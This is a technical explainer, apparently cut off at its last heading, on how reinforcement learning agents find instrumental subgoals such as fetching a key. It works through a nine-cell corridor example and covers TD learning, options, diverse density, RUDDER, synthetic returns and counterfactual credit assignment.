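# How reinforcement learning agents discover instrumental goals

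## What makes a goal instrumental

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to behave by trial and error, without being shown the right actions. The agent acts on an environment and receives a number, called the reward. A learning rule then makes the actions that brought reward more likely next time. Engineers use the method for board games, robots and, more recently, training language models to carry out long tasks.

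Reward often comes late in reinforcement learning. A chess program gets none until the game is over, and a robot in a maze gets none until it finds the way out. Before then, the agent may need to meet conditions that earn no reward themselves, such as having a key when the exit is locked. Such a condition is an instrumental goal, meaning that it is worth attaining only because it leads to something else. A terminal goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake. In reinforcement learning, the task reward, which is the signal that defines the agent's task, serves as the terminal goal, though researchers dispute whether a trained agent really has it as its goal. A designer can tell the agent about the key, but it is harder for an agent to start with only the reward, discover which of the many features of its world are means to it, and then use what it has discovered.

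### A corridor with a key

A small task can help define the terms. A corridor has nine cells, numbered from −4 to +4. The agent starts at 0 and can step left or right; a step into a wall leaves it where it was. A key lies at −4, and the agent picks it up by entering the cell. The agent can stand at the locked door at +2 without the key, but needs the key to go through. Reaching the goal at +4 gives a reward of +1 and ends the episode, which is one run of the task. There is no other reward.

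At each time step t, the agent is in a state Sₜ, takes an action Aₜ, and receives a reward Rₜ₊₁ and a new state Sₜ₊₁. Here the state must include both the agent's cell and whether it has the key, because the key determines whether a step to the right from +2 succeeds. If the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and reward, the task is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard formal setting of the field. A policy π gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state.

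The quantity the agent tries to make large is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and in the corridor it is 0.9. The shortest successful run goes four steps left and eight steps right, so the reward arrives on the twelfth step and the return from the start is 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31.

The value function gives the expected return from each state, for an agent that follows policy π from there on:

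v(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

Under the best policy, some of the corridor's values are these:

| Cell | Value without the key | Value with the key |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 0 (start) | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| +2 (door) | 0.25 | 0.90 |

An agent that stands at the door with the key is two steps from the reward, so its state is worth 0.90. An agent that stands there without the key has to walk six steps back and eight forward again, so its state is worth 0.9¹³, or 0.25. Without the key, the values fall as the agent gets closer to the goal, so distance to the reward is a poor guide to a state's value here.

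This gives a working definition. A feature, meaning some measurable aspect of the state, is an instrumental goal if it carries no reward of its own and its attainment raises the expected return. For the key one compares two states that differ in nothing else:

v(cell, key) − v(cell, no key)

The difference is 0.65 at the door, 0.42 at the start and only 0.10 at −3, where the key is already one step away. It also depends on the task and the policy. If someone unlocks the door, the difference is zero everywhere. It is also zero if the agent's policy is to stand in the corner once it has the key. This second case matters for learning because an agent early in training may well behave this way, and the key then has no value under its own value function.

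An instrumental goal must also be something the agent can influence. An agent in a corridor where the door is sometimes open does better when it is open, but the agent cannot affect the door, so an open door is luck and not a goal. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), a formal treatment of intention, includes this condition in its definition, under which an agent does not intentionally cause an outcome that it does not believe it can influence. One of its examples is a recommender system that cannot influence whether its user falls asleep and therefore cannot intend that the user does.

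### Why distant rewards are hard to learn from

The values in the table come from arithmetic, with full knowledge of the corridor. An agent has to estimate them from experience. The basic method is temporal-difference learning, or TD learning. After each step the agent moves its estimate V for the state it has just left towards the reward it got plus the discounted estimate for the state it has arrived in:

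V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

The step size α sets how far the estimate moves. The method updates one estimate using another, so it can learn before the episode ends. Q-learning, which several of the studies below use, applies the same idea to the value of taking each action in each state.

Suppose that all estimates begin at zero, that α is 1, and that the agent takes the shortest route every time. In the first episode, eleven of the twelve updates change nothing because they compare zero with zero. Only the step from +3 to the goal earns a reward. In the second episode, the state at the door with the key in hand gets its value of 0.90. Value moves back by one state per episode. In the eighth episode, it reaches the step where the agent picks up the key. Until then, the agent's estimates don't favor entering the key's cell. The starting state gets its value of 0.31 in the twelfth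 episode.

These assumptions are optimistic. In noisy environments the learning rate α has to be small. With α = 0.1, value still first reaches the start in the twelfth episode, but it is only about 3 × 10⁻¹³. An untrained agent also has not yet learned the shortest route. If it steps left or right at random, it needs 36 steps on average to find the key and another 72 to reach the goal.

Besides being slow, learning this way accumulates errors. Each update relies on the agent's own estimate for the next state, so an error in that estimate spreads to the state before it and then further back, as *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* (2026) describes. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (2026) works out how fast the error grows. Without discounting, the error at the start of a chain is the sum of the small errors left at each step. These partly cancel, and the typical error grows with the square root of the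 number of steps, so a task a hundred times as long has a starting error about ten times as large.

The obvious remedy is to look further ahead before relying on an estimate. An n-step update adds up n real rewards and only then uses V. With n = 12, one success in the corridor would be enough to give every state on the route a value. The price is that the update also takes in whatever the agent did during those steps. If it first walked to the locked door, then back for the key and on to the goal, the reward came on the sixteenth step, and a long update credits the start with 0.21 when the best route is worth 0.31. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* puts both effects in one approximate formula for a task of H steps:

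error² ≈ (H/n)·L + (1 − 1/n)²·H²·A²

L is the squared error that remains after each update, and A measures how much better or worse the recorded actions are than those of the policy being evaluated. Increasing n reduces the first term and increases the second.

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) compared a standard one-step deep Q-network with an n-step version on a task that gives a reward of −1 at every step until the last. The one-step learner made large errors in its value estimates and struggled with long horizons under every choice of hyperparameters (the settings of the learning algorithm) tested. Since this agent receives a reward at every step, rare rewards cannot explain its trouble, and the length of the task is enough to cause it.

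Better value learning can allow an agent to learn long tasks without subgoals. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) keeps ordinary TD updates and adds penalties when value estimates at distant points of a trajectory violate an inequality that optimal values must satisfy. In the longest task in the OGBench benchmark suite, a simulated humanoid must cross a giant maze for a sparse reward. The method succeeded 75.7% of the time across five versions of this task. One-step TD solved none of the five, and n-step TD stopped improving at n = 4 and then got worse. However, the method gives the agent only value estimates for states, with no skill it could reuse in a second maze.

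The same problem occurs when developers train language models to act over many turns. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) surveys credit assignment, the task of working out which earlier events were responsible for a later reward. It describes a model that picks its strategy in the first turn and sees the consequences only many turns later. Spreading one final score over all the decisions in between does not show which of them mattered. The survey cites the RAGEN experiment, in which agents with such sparse feedback settled into repetitive, safe behaviour, and rightly treats this as one study's finding rather than a general law.

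### Options

Letting the agent decide less often can shorten a task. *Chunk-Guided Q-Learning* treats a run of h actions as a single unit, which reduces the factor by which errors accumulate from 1/(1 − γ) to 1/(1 − γʰ). With the corridor's discount and runs of four actions, the factor falls from 10 to 2.9. But a run of fixed length stops after h actions, wherever the agent is. An instrumental goal calls for a unit of behaviour that stops when the agent attains the goal.

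Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, gave such units their standard form and named them options. An option has three parts:

- an initiation set, the states in which the agent may start it;
- a policy, which picks the actions while the option runs;
- a stopping rule, which gives for each state the probability that the option ends there.

Opening a door is an example of an option. The agent may start it when a door is present, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it stops when the door is open. In the corridor, "fetch the key" may start in any state where the agent doesn't have the key, its policy is to step left, and it stops as soon as the agent has the key. The episode then continues, and the agent chooses again. A single action also counts as an option that always lasts one step, so the agent can use the same procedure to choose between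 single actions and longer options.

Learning changes little in form. When an option o that began in state s stops in state s′ after k steps, having collected discounted reward r on the way, the agent updates its estimate for the whole stretch at once:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α[r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)]

The maximum is over the options o′ that the agent could start next. Suppose the corridor agent has two options, "fetch the key" and "walk to the goal", and α is still 1. The first success gives "walk to the goal" a value of 0.9⁷ = 0.48 at the key's cell. In the second episode, "fetch the key" gets a value of 0.9⁴ × 0.48 = 0.31 at the start. This is the same value as before, reached in two episodes instead of twelve.

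Sutton and colleagues tested this on a grid of four rooms joined by hallways, where a move went in the intended direction two times out of three. They built eight options by hand, two for each room, each leading to one of the room's exits. Agents with these options reached the goal much sooner than agents with only single steps, even in the first episode. But even good options can hinder an agent if they lead to the wrong subgoals. When the goal was in the middle of a room, an agent with hallway options and no single steps did worse than the others in the long run, because it could reach the goal only by chance while moving between hallways.

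Hierarchical reinforcement learning covers methods that learn and choose behaviour on more than one time scale, and options are its most common formalism. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the area, notes that options can turn hundreds of steps into a few decisions. It also notes that a fixed set of options may exclude the best policy, which single actions can always express. Discovering options can also take more experience and computation than solving the task directly, so the agent has to reuse them for the effort to be worthwhile. Discovering "fetch the key" would not be worthwhile for one corridor that the agent has to solve once, but it would be for a building full of locked doors.

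### From a reward to a plan

In the four rooms the designers knew that hallways mattered. An agent that has to find this out alone needs a longer procedure. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call its later part the STOMP progression, for subtask, option, model and planning. They take the features as given, either by an expert or by the units inside a neural network, so the work of picking out a feature and testing it comes first. Sutton and colleagues carry out their four steps in sequence but see no reason why the steps could not all run at the same time. In the corridor the whole procedure looks like this:

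1. Detect a feature that goes with higher return. Every episode that ended in reward was one in which the agent had the key.
2. Check that the feature helps to cause the reward. If a lamp lit up whenever the agent took the key, the lamp would predict reward just as well, and switching it on by hand would open nothing.
3. Pose a subtask, a small learning problem with its own reward and its own rule for stopping: get the key.
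4. Learn a skill that solves the subtask. The result is the option "fetch the key".
5. Learn a model of the skill. Started from 0, it ends at −4 with the key in hand after four steps, and collects no reward on the way.
6. Plan with the model. Fetching the key and then walking to the goal is worth 0.31 from the start, while walking to the door and waiting there is worth nothing.

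## Detecting the features that predict reward

Before an agent can treat the key as a means to the goal, it has to pick the key out from everything else it has observed. Suppose an agent explores the corridor at random for 100 episodes, each with a fixed step limit. It takes the key in 30 episodes and reaches the goal in 20, always with the key. The record of these episodes also contains the cells the agent entered, the times it walked into a wall, and anything else its sensors registered. A detector scores each of these features, and the key should rank near the top.

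These detectors need examples of success. If the agent has never reached the goal, every return is zero, so there are no differences in return for a feature to predict. Until it reaches the goal, the agent can look for novelty instead. A high score shows only that a feature is correlated with reward, so the lamp that lights up when the agent gets the key would score as high as the key itself.

### Reading the weights of a value function

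An agent that learns values may already have the scores it needs. Sutton and colleagues assume a value estimate that adds up the features of a state, each multiplied by a weight:

v̂(s) = w₁x₁(s) + w₂x₂(s) + w₃x₃(s) + …

Here xᵢ(s) is the value of feature i in state s, for example 1 if the agent has the key and 0 if it doesn't. The weight wᵢ is the feature's estimated contribution to value. The agent learns the weights by TD learning. In the simplest version, it takes the error δ, the term in square brackets in the TD update, now computed with v̂, and corrects the weights in proportion to the features:

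wᵢ ← wᵢ + αδxᵢ(Sₜ)

A feature whose value is zero keeps its old weight, so only the features present in a state share in the correction.

Suppose the agent in the corridor has one feature for each cell and one for having the key, with all weights starting at zero and α at 0.1. In the first successful episode, every error is zero until the step from +3 to the goal, where δ is 1. Two features are present in that state, "cell +3" and "has the key", and both weights rise to 0.1. From then on, the agent estimates that every state in which it has the key is worth at least 0.1, including the far end of the corridor where it picks the key up. With a separate estimate for every state, that cell had no value until the eighth episode. Sharing a weight across states carries value back faster and also gives the agent a single number that represents the key.

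A single weight also cannot show that the key adds more value in some cells than in others. Under the best policy, the key adds 0.10 to the value of cell −3 and 0.65 at the door. Fitting the weights to the state values by least squares, counting each state equally, gives the key a weight of 0.37, the average of what it adds over the six cells where the agent can stand both with and without it. This weight is much too high near the key and much too low at the door. A feature for "at the door with the key" would fix this, but someone has to supply it. If the agent had no feature for the key, the key's contribution would end up in the weights of the cells.

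The size of a weight also depends on factors other than importance. A distance in centimetres gets a weight a hundred times smaller than the same distance in metres. If two features always occur together, like the key and the lamp, the data determine only the sum of their weights, so the 0.37 may be assigned to the key, to the lamp or partly to each. When the features are units inside a neural network, the weights are just as easy to read, but it may be unclear what a heavily weighted unit responds to.

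Sutton and colleagues consider a feature worth a subtask if its weight is sometimes high and sometimes low. If the key's weight were high but never changed, the agent could learn it once, and planning would add nothing. In a building where the caretaker locks different doors on different days, the weight rises and falls, and an agent that already knows how to fetch the key can act as soon as the weight rises.

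### Comparing successes with failures

Another approach compares whole episodes instead of using value estimates. In *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals in Reinforcement Learning Using Diverse Density*, McGovern and Barto (2001) treated each episode as a bag of visited states labeled as a success or a failure. This is a multiple-instance problem, because the label applies to the whole bag and doesn't identify which states were responsible for the outcome. Diverse density is a score for such problems. A state scores high if it is close to at least one state in every successful bag and far from all states in the failed ones.

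Closeness usually takes the form k(b, x) = exp(−‖b − x‖²), which is 1 if the visited state b is the candidate x and falls towards 0 as the two move apart. The score of x multiplies one factor for each episode:

DD(x) = ∏ P(x | success) × ∏ P(x | failure)

P(x | success) = 1 − ∏ (1 − k(b, x))

P(x | failure) = ∏ (1 − k(b, x))

In the last two lines, the product runs over all states b that the agent visited in that episode. The factor for a successful episode is close to 1 if the agent came near x at least once, while the factor for a failed episode is close to 1 only if the agent never came near x.

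McGovern and Barto tested the method in gridworlds with rooms and doorways. Every path from one room to the next passes through a doorway, so doorways score highly, and the agent can learn options for reaching them. The agent discovered these subgoals while it was still learning the task. They sped up that learning, and the agent could reuse the options in related tasks.

The corridor shows two weaknesses of the score. If only successful episodes are used, as in the earliest experiments, every cell, including the starting cell, gets the same perfect score as the key, because a successful agent has to walk the whole corridor. Similarly, in the gridworlds, states near the start and the goal scored higher than the doorway, and the designers had to use their own knowledge of the task to exclude those states.

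Adding the failed episodes overcorrects because the score is a product, so a single failed episode that contains a state reduces that state's score to zero. The agent had the key in 10 of its 80 failures, so the key scores zero, and only the goal itself is certain to keep a nonzero score. Comparing frequencies works better here, since the key occurs in all of the successes and 12.5% of the failures, while the starting cell occurs in every episode.

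Products also fail when there is more than one way to succeed. Suppose a red key and a blue key both open the door, and the agent used the red one in 12 successes and the blue one in 8. Each key is missing from some successful episodes, so each scores close to zero, even though the agent always needs one of them.

Comparing frequencies can produce many false positives when there are many candidate features. Suppose a feature unrelated to reward occurs in 30 of the 100 episodes. On average it will occur in 6 of the 20 successes, but about 3% of such features will occur in 10 or more by chance. Among 10,000 such features, around 300 will look moderately promising. The key, which occurs in all 20 successes, still stands out clearly, but a feature that helps only a little does not.

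*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Multilevel Subgoal Discovery* (Demin and Ponomaryov, 2022) makes the comparison for individual actions. The agent gets a goal but no reward function. It collects rules such as "in this situation, this action has this result" and estimates each rule's probability from how often it has held. A longer rule counts as a law only if it is more reliable than every shorter version. In the corridor, "at +2, a step right leads to +3" holds some of the time, and adding "has the key" makes it hold every time. The 10 episodes in which the agent had the key and still ran out of time do not lower this rule's estimated probability, because the rule covers only what happens at the door.

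Their agent similarly defines subgoals as states that make its available policies for the goal more effective if it reaches them first. The test task was a grid with numbered types of item, where the agent can pick up an item of type 3 only after one of type 2, and so on. Its sensors don't show which type it has just picked up, so it has to invent the feature "has picked up type 2" itself. This approach can fail when the agent searches for rules. The number of shortest reliable rules can grow exponentially, so the agent tries all rules up to a certain length and extends only those that improve with each added condition. It can therefore miss the rule for opening a door with two locks, where neither key helps without the other, unless the initial length is large enough to include both keys.

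### Crediting each step with a change in the prediction

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, recast the search for important steps as a prediction problem. They took complete episodes and their returns and trained a network to predict, after every step, what the return of the whole episode would be. If the prediction jumps at some step, then something happened there that matters for the return. With Ĝₜ for the prediction after step t, counting from zero, the credit for each step is

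h₀ = Ĝ₀

hₜ = Ĝₜ − Ĝₜ₋₁

After the last step T, a correction G − Ĝ_T accounts for the difference between the actual return G and the final prediction Ĝ_T. The agent then learns from these credits instead of the original reward.

Suppose each of the 100 episodes has an undiscounted return of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the network's only input is whether the agent has taken the key. At the start, the network predicts 0.20 because 20 of the 100 episodes succeed. Once the agent takes the key, the prediction rises to 20/30, or 0.67, so this step receives a credit of 0.47.

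| Episodes | First step | Taking the key | All later steps | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 with key and goal | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 10 with key, no goal | 0.20 | 0.47 | −0.67 | 0 |
| 70 without key | 0.20 | none | −0.20 | 0 |

A network that also took the agent's cell and the time left as inputs would assign credit more finely. It would give a little credit to steps towards the key, and its prediction would fall as time ran out. The 0.47 is also not comparable with the 0.42 that the key adds at the start under the best policy, because here the agent acts at random and rewards are not discounted.

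The credits have a useful property. In the 30 episodes where the agent took the key, the later steps bring 0.33 twenty times and −0.67 ten times, which averages to zero. When the predictions are accurate, the credit an agent can expect in the future is always zero on average. It can then judge an action by averaging the credit that arrives immediately, with no need to pass value back along a chain of states. Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that this happens exactly when the expected credit for a step is the difference between two neighbouring action values:

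E[hₜ] = q(sₜ, aₜ) − q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

Here q(s, a) is the expected return after action a in state s under the original reward.

Replacing the reward with these credits doesn't change which policy is best. The credits in an episode add up to G, its original return, because each prediction is added once and subtracted once. Every policy therefore keeps its expected return, and the best policy is still the best. This holds even if the network predicts badly, but it requires a discount factor of 1, which RUDDER assumes. With γ = 0.9, a reward moved to an earlier step would count for more, and the totals would no longer match. The result also doesn't guarantee that the agent will reach the best policy. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult to prove, because learning may settle on a worse one.

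The choice of network and inputs strongly affects which steps get credit. In the corridor, the state always includes whether the agent has the key, so a network can predict the return from the last state alone. The step that took the key then gets no credit, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues call "explaining away". To prevent this, they give the network the difference between each state and the one before, so that the key appears in the input only when the agent takes it. They use an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence step by step and can store events in a memory. If it stores nothing new, its prediction barely changes and the step gets almost no credit. A network without memory has to predict the return afresh from each state, so every small fluctuation in its predictions would look like an important event.

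RUDDER produced large speed-ups on artificial tasks. In one, an agent starts in the middle of a grid and only its first two moves matter. Going up and then right loses 50 points at once and gains 150 at the end, while any other opening gains 50 at once and nothing later. With a delay of 6 steps, RUDDER learned the better opening in about 1,000 episodes, while Q(λ), a form of Q-learning that spreads each error over several earlier steps, took 14,700. With a delay of 10 steps, the figures were 1,200 and 44,000. This comparison leaves out Monte Carlo learning, which averages complete returns. Arjona-Medina and colleagues note that it would solve this particular task very fast.

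Monte Carlo learning does appear in another of their tasks, where the delay varied over a wider range:

| Episodes needed | Delay of 10 steps | Delay of 35 steps |
|---|---|---|
| RUDDER | 3,500 | 3,900 |
| Monte Carlo | 10,900 | 50,500 |
| Q-learning | 66,100 | 383,400 |

RUDDER's learning time hardly changed with the delay, as one would expect of a method that credits the important step directly. But these tasks were designed to expose the weaknesses of the rival methods, so the ratios are little evidence of how the methods compare on ordinary problems.

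RUDDER's advantage was much smaller on 52 Atari games. Arjona-Medina and colleagues added it to PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and ran each game with three random seeds. RUDDER learned faster on average in 32 games and plain PPO in 20. In the last games of training, RUDDER had the higher average score in 29 and PPO in 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gains were considerable in four games that the researchers had selected for their delayed rewards, including Bowling, where RUDDER credited the actions that steer the ball. RUDDER's extra network takes time to train and has trouble with very long sequences, and for Atari it worked on chunks of 500 frames. When rewards come promptly, the agent may gain nothing from the extra training.

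### Fitting the return as a sum

The LSTM is not essential to the idea. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several simpler ways to divide up a return. The most direct gives each pair of state and action an unknown reward r̂ and chooses these rewards so that their sum over an episode matches its return as closely as possible:

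minimize E[(G − Σ r̂(sₜ, aₜ))²]

Suppose the sum has only two terms, a constant for every episode and one for the event "took the key". Episodes without the key return 0 and episodes with it return 0.67 on average, so the regression sets the constant to 0 and gives the key 0.67. RUDDER gave the key 0.47 on the same data. Both figures are correct. They differ because RUDDER compares the agent's expected return after taking the key with its expected return at the start, when it might still take the key later, while the regression compares episodes that include the key with episodes that don't.

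A regression also ignores the order of events, so it can fail to credit the key. If the sum also includes a second event, "passed the door", the best fit assigns all the credit to the door and none to the key, because episodes in which the agent took the key but never passed the door all returned 0. RUDDER would still credit the key, because its prediction rises as soon as the agent has it, and would credit the door only with the further rise.

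Another method spreads the return evenly over all the steps of an episode. Averaging over many episodes then separates useful steps from the rest to some extent. If episodes have equal length, a step's credit is proportional to the average return of the episodes that contain it. That average is 0.67 for taking the key and 0.20 for leaving the start. But it is also about 0.67 for walking into a wall while holding the key, so many idle steps get as much credit as taking the key. A third variant fits the return using a random selection of steps from each episode, which reduces computation for long episodes but makes the estimates less accurate.

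### Finding which past states add to a later reward

These decompositions start from the return of the whole episode. If an episode contains many unrelated rewards, the effect of the key has to show through all of them. Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, instead explain the reward at each single step by the states that came before it. Their agent stores a representation of every state in the episode so far and trains three networks, b, c and g, to fit

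rₜ ≈ b(sₜ) + g(sₜ) × [c(s₀) + c(s₁) + … + c(sₜ₋₁)]

The term b(sₜ) is the reward expected from the current state alone. Each c(s) is the amount an earlier state adds to a later reward. The gate g(sₜ) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much earlier states count toward the current reward. It should be close to 1 at a locked door and close to 0 in the middle of an empty room.

The network c takes a single state as input, so once it has been trained on past episodes, the agent can apply it to its current state. The output is the synthetic return, an estimate of the reward this state will bring later. The agent adds a multiple of this estimate to the ordinary reward and learns from the total by TD. When the agent takes the key, it gets a bonus immediately, however far away the door is.

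The experiments used IMPALA, an agent that learns from many parallel copies of the environment. One of the tasks, Key-to-Door, resembles the corridor. The agent spends 15 steps in a room with a key, which brings no reward when taken. It then spends 60 steps in another room collecting apples worth 1 point each. In the final phase it can open a door for 5 points, but only if it took the key. The apples are included to make the effect of the door on total reward harder to detect. Plain IMPALA learned to collect the apples but did not learn to take the key reliably. With synthetic returns, it learned both. The output of c rose sharply when the agent took the key and stayed near zero afterwards.

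In a variant of the task, the agent got no reward for opening the door but lost a point for every step in the final phase. The key helped only by ending these penalties sooner. Raposo and colleagues found the same rise at the key. The network had learned how much better off the agent was with the key than without it, even with no reward at the door.

The best-known result comes from the Atari game Skiing, where the player steers through gates and receives the penalty for all missed gates at the end. IMPALA failed on its own, but with synthetic returns it reached human performance in under 1.5 billion steps. Agent57, the previous record holder, had needed 43.5 billion in its best run. For this game, Raposo and colleagues fitted b first, then used past states to predict only the remaining reward. They also trained the agent on synthetic returns alone, without the game's own reward.

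The published curves for Skiing show the best 4 of 40 runs, each with its own settings, and the other runs varied widely. Forty runs of 1.5 billion steps would total 60 billion steps, more than Agent57's best run took, although Raposo and colleagues stopped the less promising runs early. With good settings, the method can solve Skiing with far less experience than its predecessor, but the experience needed to find those settings offsets much of that reduction.

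The formula assumes that each state matters for only one later state, so it does not fit a key that opens five doors. If several past states predict the same reward, the formula does not determine which of them gets the credit. The current state can also get all the credit. In the corridor, the agent can reach the goal cell only if it has had the key, so b can predict the reward from that cell alone, leaving nothing for c to predict. Key-to-Door avoids this problem because the agent can also reach the final phase without the key.

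Synthetic returns also lack RUDDER's guarantee, because the bonus is added to the ordinary reward. The same reward can therefore count twice, and the total for an episode can change. RUDDER rewards only a change in the prediction, so an agent gets nothing for continuing to hold the key. A bonus that depends on the state could in principle reward that agent at every step. Raposo and colleagues did not find double counting to be a problem in practice. They attribute this to a low discount factor, which separates the short delays that TD handles from the long ones left to c.

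### Longer tasks

The experiments with RUDDER and synthetic returns are between five and eight years old and cover small grids and Atari games. RUDDER's formula would apply unchanged to a language model that gets one score after many turns. A second model would read the transcript, estimate the chance of success after each turn, and credit the turn with the change in that estimate. RUDDER's known weaknesses would also apply. The transcripts are very long, and each success or failure that the second model learns from requires a complete run of the task.

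Looking for important decisions at a coarser scale can make the search easier. Klissarov and colleagues give the example of a researcher whose experiment has gone wrong. The researcher typed thousands of keystrokes but made only a few choices about the data and the evaluation, so it is easier to first find the choice that mattered and then search within it for a mistyped character. An agent with options can do the same. On the shortest route through the corridor, a detector that looks at single actions has twelve steps to compare. If the agent acts through "fetch the key" and "walk to the goal", the detector has only two. But the agent must already have the option "fetch the key", which it could only have built after some cruder method had picked out the key.

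## Telling causes of reward from mere signs of it

The lamp lights up whenever the agent has the key, so it is as closely correlated with success as the key is. In the 100 episodes of random exploration, the agent reached the goal in 20 of the 30 episodes with the lamp lit, or 67%, and in none of the 70 without. If the agent is given a switch and lights the lamp at the start of each of another 100 episodes, but otherwise explores at random as before, it will still take the key in about 30 episodes and reach the goal in about 20, which is the base rate of 20%.

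### Observing a feature and setting it

Causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect, has a notation for this difference:

P(goal | lamp lit) = 0.67

P(goal | do(lamp lit)) = 0.20

P(goal | lamp lit) is the success rate in episodes where the agent saw a lit lamp. The word "do" marks an intervention, in which the agent sets the lamp itself and overrides whatever normally controls it. In the original episodes, a lit lamp meant that the agent had the key. The switch breaks that connection, and the lamp itself has no effect on success.

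The key passes the same test. If someone took it away, the agent would never reach the goal. If someone gave the agent the key at the start of every episode, the agent would succeed more than 67% of the time, because it would have the whole episode left and would not have to start from the far end of the corridor. So even for a real cause, the observed success rate can differ from the rate after an intervention.

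The test with the switch needs little data. In 20 episodes with the lamp switched on, the agent would reach the goal about 4 times if the lamp has no effect, and about 13 times if it helps as much as it appeared to in the original record.

Without a switch, the agent couldn't tell whether the lamp or the key caused the reward, but it wouldn't need to. It could light the lamp only by taking the key, so pursuing the lamp would work just as well as pursuing the key. Confusing the two starts to matter when the agent gets another way to light the lamp.

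### Crediting an action only for what it changes

An exploring agent already runs small experiments, since it chooses its own actions. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, use these choices to measure how much an action changes the chance of a later reward. They call their method COCOA, for counterfactual contribution analysis. For an action a in state s and a later rewarding outcome u, the contribution coefficient is

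w(s, a, u) = N(u | s, a) / N(u | s) − 1

N(u | s, a) is the expected number of times outcome u occurs after the agent takes action a in state s. N(u | s) is the same expectation when the agent chooses its action using its usual policy. The coefficient is positive if the action makes the outcome more likely and zero if it makes no difference.

Suppose the agent presses the lamp's switch at the start of half its episodes. It reaches the goal 20% of the time whether or not it does, so the coefficient for pressing is 0.20/0.20 − 1 = 0. Now suppose that at −3, without the key, the agent steps left half the time and right half the time. It later reaches the goal 60% of the time after stepping left and 20% after stepping right, or 40% overall. Stepping left, towards the key, has a coefficient of 0.60/0.40 − 1 = 0.5, and stepping right has a coefficient of 0.20/0.40 − 1 = −0.5.

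Predicting the future after every possible action is hard. By Bayes' rule, the agent can get the same coefficient by looking back from the outcome:

w(s, a, u) = P(a | s, u) / π(a | s) − 1

P(a | s, u) is the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that u followed. In the example, three quarters of the successes from −3 began with a step left, so the coefficient is again 0.75/0.50 − 1 = 0.5. A neural network can learn these probabilities by predicting past actions from the state and the later reward.

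Meulemans and colleagues show that the coefficients correspond to interventions. Once the state is fixed, only the policy and chance determine the action, much as a coin toss determines who gets a drug in a medical trial. This fails if the policy also uses something that affects the reward but is missing from the state. A coefficient could then mislead in the same way as the lamp.

To train the agent, COCOA multiplies each later reward by the coefficient and credits the action with the result. The coefficient does not shrink with the delay, whereas ordinary discounting at γ = 0.9 reduces a reward that arrives 100 steps after the agent takes the key to less than 0.003% of its value.

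Which actions get credit depends on the outcome the method looks back from. An earlier method, hindsight credit assignment, looked back from the later state instead of the reward. Suppose the agent takes the key in half its episodes and then collects an apple, which it would have collected without the key. If it took the key, the state at the apple includes the key, so the probability that it took the key, given that state, is 1. The coefficient is 1/0.5 − 1 = 1, and the key gets credit for the apple. Looking back from the apple's reward gives 0.5/0.5 − 1 = 0, so the key gets no credit. If every sequence of actions leads to a different state, hindsight credit assignment becomes identical to REINFORCE, a basic learning method that credits each action with all the reward after it.

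Meulemans and colleagues tested this on a simplified Key-to-Door task, with 100 steps between the key and the door to a treasure, and with apples of varying value. With exact coefficients, COCOA solved the task almost immediately and matched a method that had perfect action values. Hindsight credit assignment did barely better than REINFORCE and didn't learn to take the key consistently. When neural networks learned the coefficients, COCOA still needed fewer episodes than the other methods across 30 runs. As the researchers moved the door further away, the other methods got worse, while COCOA stayed fairly stable. The researchers built this task to isolate the problem COCOA addresses, so the results are good evidence that the mechanism works but little evidence of how it would perform in large environments.

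COCOA got noticeably worse when the treasure had the same reward value as some of the apples, because it could no longer tell them apart by their reward. A variant that learns features of the rewarding object avoided this problem. A harder limitation is that the network learns only from episodes under the current policy, and the simplest version learns only by tracing back from rewards, so it has few examples when rewards are rare.

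The coefficient also depends on how often the agent already takes the action. Once the agent always steps left at −3, both probabilities in the backward formula are 1 and the coefficient is zero, even though the agent still needs the key. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) similarly finds that COCOA gives no credit to actions without a causal effect but can also give none to actions that have one. The coefficients are therefore more useful for finding subgoals while the agent still varies its behaviour.

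These coefficients are averages over many episodes. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) addresses the stricter question of what would have happened under a different action, with everything else unchanged. Suppose the caretaker leaves the door open one day, and the agent walks through carrying the key. The key helps on average, but that day the agent would have got through without it. Answering the stricter question requires working out which chance events occurred in that episode. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) avoids learning a counterfactual model by counting how often events and outcomes occur. This gives an exact test in a small environment, where the agent can keep such counts in a table, but makes the method less general.

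With language models, researchers often estimate the effect of a change instead of running the experiment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* describes C3, a method that compares the actual result of a conversation with the result expected if a default turn had replaced one of the model's turns. Usually, a language model estimates how the changed conversation would have continued, and nobody runs it in the environment. The credit a turn gets therefore depends on which default and which model the researchers choose. The survey also warns that knowing how a run ended isn't enough to distinguish luck from a causal contribution.

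### Learning which variables affect which

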